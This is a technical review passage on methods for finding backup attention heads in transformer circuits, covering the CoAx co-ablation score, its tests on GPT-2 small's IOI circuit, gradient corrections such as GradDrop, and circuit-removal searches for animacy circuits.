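Let $S$ be the primary set, $u$ a candidate and $z_M$ the logits after ablating a set $M$, with $z_0$ for the intact model. Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating $u$ twice:

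$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}.$$

Their score, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), is the growth in the size of this effect:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2\Big].$$

Here $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$, and $\bar{v}$ is the average logit change weighted by those probabilities. The effect size is therefore the variance of the logit changes under the same weighting, which a researcher can compute without knowing the right answer. A shift that raises every logit equally has an effect size of zero, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

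For small changes, $\mathcal{E}$ is about twice the KL divergence, which can make additive contributions look redundant. CoAx avoids this by taking the second measurement from $z_S$ and keeping the same weights $p_i$. If the contributions of $u$ and $S$ simply add, the two effects are identical and the score is zero.

The CoAx score compares only the sizes of effects, so it can miss a component whose effect changes sign. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, noising backup head 11.2 raised the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and lowered it by 0.24 after the name movers were removed. On that metric alone, CoAx would give the head a negative score, because $0.24^2$ is less than $0.36^2$.

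Each candidate requires two forward evaluations over the prompts, and all candidates share two more. For the 141 heads of GPT-2 small outside the primary set, the total is 284 evaluations, or 283 if the researcher already has the intact logits. With 48 prompts, scoring took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B on a single GPU.

### Interactions of every order

When there are several primary components, a candidate may back up one of them, or matter only when two or three are missing. The two-part interaction term extends to larger sets, with $I_T$ as the part of the joint effect of ablating a set $T$ that its smaller subsets do not account for. The effect of ablating a set $S$ is then the sum of $I_T$ over all non-empty subsets $T$ of $S$.

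The proof in Gong and colleagues subtracts one such sum from another. The effect of ablating $u$ after $S$ equals the effect of ablating $S$ and $u$ together minus the effect of ablating $S$. Interactions among the primaries alone occur in both sums and cancel, which leaves only the terms that contain $u$. Taking away the effect of $u$ by itself gives

$$\delta z_{u|S} - \delta z_u = \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}.$$

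A search through pairs would find nothing in an OR gate with three branches, because every pairwise interaction is zero. If $S$ contains two of the branches, removing all of $S$ at once exposes the third.

The identity holds for any function of the ablated set, so it is not evidence that a model contains backups. It also gives only the sum of the interactions, in which positive and negative ones can cancel. Higher-order interactions seem to matter little in the IOI circuit, since a version that used only pairs scored 0.927 on the test below, compared with 0.941 for CoAx. The pairs-only version needed 567 forward evaluations, while CoAx needed 283.

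### Recovering the eight documented backups

For the main test, Gong and colleagues supplied the three name movers as the primary set and ranked the other 141 heads on 96 IOI prompts. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. The comparison included GradDrop, a correction to attribution patching that Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed in *AtP*.

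| Score | Intact model | Name movers removed | Growth between the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ablation effect | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing scores before and after the removal, whichever score a researcher uses. Measuring only after the removal is not enough, because heads that were already important stay near the top of the ranking. Attribution patching needs one forward and one backward pass in each state, so it reaches 0.911 with a tiny fraction of the computation that the 283 evaluations take, although it requires a known answer.

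The main comparison, 0.941 for the new method against 0.665 for the best intact-state score, gives the new method an advantage. The intact-state scores are computed without information about which heads are primary, and they are meant to find important heads rather than backups. The researchers' version of EAP-IG, which scored 0.581, interpolates one attention layer at a time, so the name movers in other layers stay at full strength. Their baselines also omit denoising, which ranked four of the backups highly in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment.

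A ranking can also have a high ROC-AUC and many false positives when only 8 of 141 heads are backups. The top eight heads in the CoAx ranking included four documented backups, and the top 20 included six.

The ranking depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. When these sets were used as the primary set, the average score for finding the backups fell to 0.40. The primary set does not need to be complete, since supplying one name mover gave 0.94 and supplying two gave 0.97. Including unrelated heads lowers the score more than leaving out name movers does. Adding one, two, three or four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.92, 0.84, 0.81 and 0.74 respectively.

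The test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by knocking out the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy it, took the three with the largest direct contributions as primaries, and treated five weak contributors as backups. The three primaries were exactly the documented name movers, and three of the five weak heads were documented backups. CoAx scored 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

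Simpler methods come close to CoAx or beat it on the documented labels. Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution to the answer scored 0.971. This older method closely follows how the backups were originally found. It requires the correct and incorrect names in advance, and its top eight heads repeatedly included 10.7, which works against the right answer. Ranking heads by attention to the correct name scored 0.96. Co-activation ranks heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers across prompts, and it scored 0.93 without any ablation. The proof does not rule out this result, because co-activation compares components with each other.

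### Testing the selected heads

Matching a list of labels doesn't establish that the selected heads keep the model working. Gong and colleagues ran three further tests on the top eight heads from each method:

- Freezing removes the name movers, holds the selected heads at their intact outputs and records the further loss in logit difference.
- The incompleteness test adds the selected heads to a circuit that lacks backups. It then compares how much the circuit and the full model lose when the name movers go.
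- The knockout test removes the name movers and the selected heads, and measures how far the logit difference ends up from its value after removing the name movers and the documented backups.

| Selected heads | Documented backups among them | Loss when frozen | Incompleteness | Distance from documented knockout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Documented backups | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
| CoAx | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
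| Ablation effect after removal only | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| GradDrop | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

The freezing loss of 0.90 shows that the model relies on a change in the output of the CoAx heads. It doesn't show that CoAx selected better heads than the other methods, because GradDrop's selection contains no documented backups and has a larger loss. One possible reason for that larger loss is that freezing a head such as 10.7 would keep it opposing the answer at full strength after the name movers were removed.

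Adding the CoAx heads lowered the incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. But this test uses a single knockout, the same one CoAx used to select the heads, whereas Wang and colleagues' criterion covers every subset of the circuit. The lowest score, 0.18, came from a selection with only one documented backup, so a circuit can reproduce the size of the model's response with largely different heads.

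The CoAx knockout matches the documented one only loosely in logit difference, though Gong and colleagues describe the match as close. Its average gap of 0.99 is the smallest they found, tied with a variant of CoAx that divides the two effects instead of subtracting them. But the documented knockout leaves a logit difference of only about 1.27, and knocking out random heads gives a gap of 1.24. The output distributions agree better, with a KL divergence of 0.17 for CoAx and 0.47 for random heads.

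### Results beyond the documented backups

No other circuit has a comparable list of documented backups, so the wider tests rely on indirect measures. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of primary head in turn: name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads. They then froze each remaining head and counted the further loss as that head's repair. Across three prompt formats for each kind of head, the rank correlation between CoAx and measured repair was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.123.

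The correlation averaged just 0.030 for duplicate-token heads, and even for the name movers it averaged only 0.204. A correlation over all the candidates may understate how well CoAx picks out the few that matter, since most heads probably do almost no repair and their order is mostly noise. Still, these averages are much weaker support than the result on the eight backups.

The researchers also tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on continuing repeated sequences of random tokens. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen by CoAx. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads. It also did more damage in five of the eight models than removing the four with the model's next ten induction heads, which was a harder comparison.

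Conditioning on the primary set added little in this experiment. Averaged over model families, removing the heads CoAx selected did 6.70 times as much damage as removing random heads, compared with 6.59 times for attribution patching and 6.86 for GradDrop. Neither gradient method used any information from after the primary set was removed. Qwen2.5-7B raised all three averages with a ratio of about 22. The damage measure is also questionable, because the researchers themselves warned that the most damaging heads in the IOI knockout test were the furthest from the documented backups.

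An analyst also has to supply the primary set for CoAx, and Gong and colleagues treat finding that set as a separate problem. Ablating one component at a time is an unreliable way to choose the set, because self-repair hides primary components as well as backups.

### Corrections to the gradient

GradDrop can help find primary components that a gradient-based search would miss. Kramár and colleagues designed it for components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the output directly and its effect through later layers subtracts 0.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient-based estimate of the subtracted amount is 1.0 instead of 0.8, the estimated total is zero and the search discards the head.

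GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute scores. If the opposing effect in the example runs through a single layer, blocking that layer gives a score of 1.0. In a 12-layer model, with the paper's scaling, the average is then 1/11, or about 0.09, so the head no longer scores zero. In Pythia-12B, two of the three neurons whose rankings improved most had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

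GradDrop needs as many backward passes as the model has layers, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues found that it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt. It also can't find the idle backup in the worked case, because blocking gradients leaves the primary signal at $q = 1$, so the slope for $b$ remains zero in every pass. This fits GradDrop's intact-state score of 0.665.

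Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, deal with redundancy inside a single attention head. A head's attention weights must sum to 1. If it splits its attention equally between two positions with the same value, suppressing either position moves the weight to the other and the output stays the same. Suppressing both changes it. They call this attention self-repair and prove that it makes gradients nearly vanish. For attention score $a_j$, with weight $s_j$,

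$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k),$$

where $g_k$ is the sensitivity of the output to weight $s_k$. When every position with substantial weight has the same $g$, the only terms left are those with tiny $s_k$.

To fix this, they recompute the attention weights at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which flattens them. They use a temperature of 2, which raises the third position's weight from 0.3% to 3.9% when the attention scores are 5, 5 and 0. Its value, which differs from the other two, then contributes to the gradient. They also treat the normalisation factor as constant, which removes repair through normalisation, and halve gradients at multiplications, because standard backpropagation counts an input twice if it feeds both factors.

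On the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the combined method averaged 2.13 for how strongly its circuits perform the task, compared with 1.56 for the best version of EAP-IG. The two methods were about equal in how closely their circuits match the full model. The gain may therefore come mostly from separating components that help from components that hinder, as Edin and colleagues suggest. They tested the three corrections separately only when measuring the importance of input words, where the temperature change usually mattered least.

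They also caution that the joint effect is not always the right quantity to estimate. If an intervention would change only one of the attention scores, the ordinary gradient describes its effect better. The correction applies to positions within one head, so it does not directly address cases where one head takes over another's function.

Redundancy can also reverse the usual error, so that gradients are large for components that do little damage when ablated alone. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradient scores with ablation effects in transformers that reverse or sort sequences. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal but 0.27 for sorting, and as low as −0.18 in individual training runs. The gradient scores were too high for early-layer components and too low for late-layer ones. But removing the overrated early components together did 14 times as much damage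 as predicted from ablating them separately.

Ye calls the functional impact of these early components negligible, but the joint result suggests that this is true only of their individual effects. A gradient ranking that places them high may correctly reflect their importance as a group, even though it conflicts with the single-ablation results.

### Removing a circuit and searching again

Researchers can also look for backups by deleting a whole discovered circuit and running the search again on the rest of the model. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* applies this test to four models that predict whether a sentence will continue with an animate noun. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" should continue with something inanimate, such as "storm". The metric is the average logit of several hundred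 animate nouns minus that of several hundred inanimate ones.

After removing each model's circuit, the researchers reran EAP-IG on the remaining edges and evaluated circuits of many sizes. None had a faithfulness above 0.0005. They then removed only the 20 highest-ranked connections, which correspond to 22 to 36 edges in the underlying graph. The best faithfulness in the rest of the network was between 0.016 and 0.056. They concluded that none of the four models had a strong, compact backup circuit.

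The researchers acknowledge that a backup might appear with a different objective or different data, or might consist of a much larger and more diffuse set of edges. The original circuit may also have already contained the backups, in which case deleting it would remove the primary and backup pathways together. EAP-IG can attribute importance to every branch of an OR gate, and the circuits covered 7% to 13% of the ranked connections, except in Qwen 3 4B.

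The smaller removal has a different weakness. The connection from the input to the first MLP had one of the highest scores, and the study suggests that this MLP prepares information about the verb for later layers. If two redundant pathways both depend on this MLP, cutting it off would disable both. Removing the name movers in the IOI task, by contrast, leaves the earlier steps intact, so the backups still receive their inputs. A closer equivalent for animacy would be to remove only the later MLPs that write the preference to the logits, then look for components whose effect has grown.
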